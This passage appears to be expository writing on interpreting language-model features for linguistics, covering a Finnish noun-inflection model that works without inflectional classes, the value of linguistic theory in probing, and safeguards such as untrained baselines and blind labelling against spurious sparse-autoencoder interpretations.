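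Shared features in a model can't settle linguists' argument over whether grammatical categories are universal or language-specific. A model trained on many languages has to fit them into one set of weights, which encourages reusing a feature wherever two languages are similar enough. We would expect Brinkmann and colleagues' shared latents if categories were universal, but also if they were language-specific and overlapped a lot.

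### Finnish nouns without inflectional classes

Finnish shows that a category can be visible in a system that nobody designed to use it. Finnish nouns have two numbers and fourteen cases, and grammarians sort them into inflectional classes by how their stems and endings change. Nikolaev, Chuang and Baayen (2025), in *Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models*, describe how much the classifications have varied:

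| Source | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| First published grammar (1649) | 8 |
| Several grammarians from 1832 on | none |
| Large dictionary (1961) | 82 |
| Later dictionary (1994) | 49 |

The 1649 grammar followed Latin models. It treated -an, -en and -on as different genitive endings, while modern linguists see one ending, -n, after different stem vowels. The dictionary with 82 classes separated "susi" (wolf) and "tosi" (true) because of a single rare form, and the later dictionary put them in the same class.

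Nikolaev and colleagues used the 49 classes to evaluate a model that has no stems, classes or inflection rules. The model represents a word by its sequences of four letters. For example, "vuonna", a form of the word for "year", consists of #vuo, vuon, uonn, onna and nna#, where # marks a word boundary. Each sequence has its own list of numbers, and the model adds these lists to predict the word's embedding, which represents its meaning. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (Baayen, Berg and Mohamed, 2025) reports that the model identified 76% of the forms it was trained on and 64% of 14,577 rare forms it had never seen.

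The model did better on new forms from large classes than from small ones, so someone who saw only its results might think it had learned the classes. Nikolaev and colleagues also found that the classes were partly visible in the word embeddings. A probe could therefore recover some of the classes, even though the system that uses these embeddings has no step that assigns a noun to a class.

Part of this visibility may come from spelling. The embeddings were made with fastText, which normally builds a word's embedding partly from its letter sequences, and nouns in the same class tend to end in similar letters. That would weaken any claim that classes reflect meaning, but it would strengthen the warning about probes, since a probe could detect a grammatical class from spelling alone.

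The model did develop something close to case endings. The numbers for the final sequence "una#" correlated at 0.87 with the average embedding of nouns in the essive singular, the case that "una#" marks. The model uses these numbers directly in computing its answer, whereas the evidence for the 49 classes shows only that an analyst can recover them.

The study shows that one simple system can inflect Finnish nouns fairly well without classes, which is enough to reject the argument that a system must contain classes to do so. It can't show that Finnish speakers don't use classes.

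### The case for starting with a theory

Researchers still have reason to use linguistic theory. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that language models can inform linguistics but don't replace it. In their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they say that anyone explaining how language works in a brain or a model has to use the constructs of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them".

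This seems right, at least for testing. Without a hypothesis about what a latent tracks, a researcher has no reason to try it on "sheep" instead of "lamps". Knowing the grammar also helps researchers choose fair comparisons. Futrell and Mahowald note that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a higher probability than "The ancient crustaceans expired", because its words are more common. Comparing "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The keys to the cabinet is" avoids this problem, but only someone who knows about agreement would think of it.

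Predictions from theory can also fail, which is a good sign that the method does not simply find whatever researchers predict. Solinsky and Pakhomov predicted singular latents, but these mostly did not appear. They took this as a sign that their method was "not so overpowered as to be unfalsifiable".

*Looking forward* (2025) suggests that if a flexible learning algorithm comes to represent something similar to a particular linguistic theory, this would be compelling evidence that the analysis is possible, and even computationally efficient. However, a model supports one theory over its rivals only when that theory predicts something about the model that the others don't. If researchers can recover both UD and SUD trees from the same model, then both analyses are possible, and the result doesn't favour either.

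Theory-led searches, however, can't find categories that no grammarian has thought of, and a model might well have some. Starting with latents that reappear across seeds, and only then asking which theory fits them, would make such categories easier to find.

### Safeguards

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard methods appeared to find signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish. It warns that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of random networks, and recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a latent that might track English subjects, useful precautions would be:

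| Safeguard | What the researcher would do |
|---|---|
| Rival labels | Compare "subject" with "first noun" and "the one who acts", using sentences like "Yesterday the dog was chased by the cat" and "In the park the dog barked" |
| Predictions fixed in advance | Write down which words should activate the latent, and what result would count against the label, before looking |
| Blind labelling | Show labellers the passages without telling them how the latent was chosen |
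| Untrained baselines | Repeat the search in a random network, and in one with trained embeddings and random later layers |
| Several seeds | Retrain the SAE and check whether the latent, or a group that covers the same region, comes back |
| More than one annotation scheme | Score the latent against both UD and SUD, next to a simple baseline such as linking neighbouring words |

Blind labelling and untrained baselines work best together. Suppose labellers see 100 latents from a trained model and 100 from an untrained one, in random order, and give grammatical labels to 30 of the trained latents and 12 of the untrained ones (invented numbers). We would then expect about 12 of the 30 labels even from a network that has learned nothing. The difference of 18 has a margin of error of about 11, so a study of this size could show that training matters, but not how much. It also couldn't show which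 of the 30 labels are correct, so each would still need testing on words that distinguish it from competing labels.

Each check can also miss some errors. In the quarter-circle example, every well-trained SAE of the same design would find the same three directions, so agreement between seeds would make the false categories look more real. An SAE with four latents would divide the quarter circle at different points. If the boundaries between "noun" and "verb" move whenever the dictionary size changes, they probably come from the SAE.
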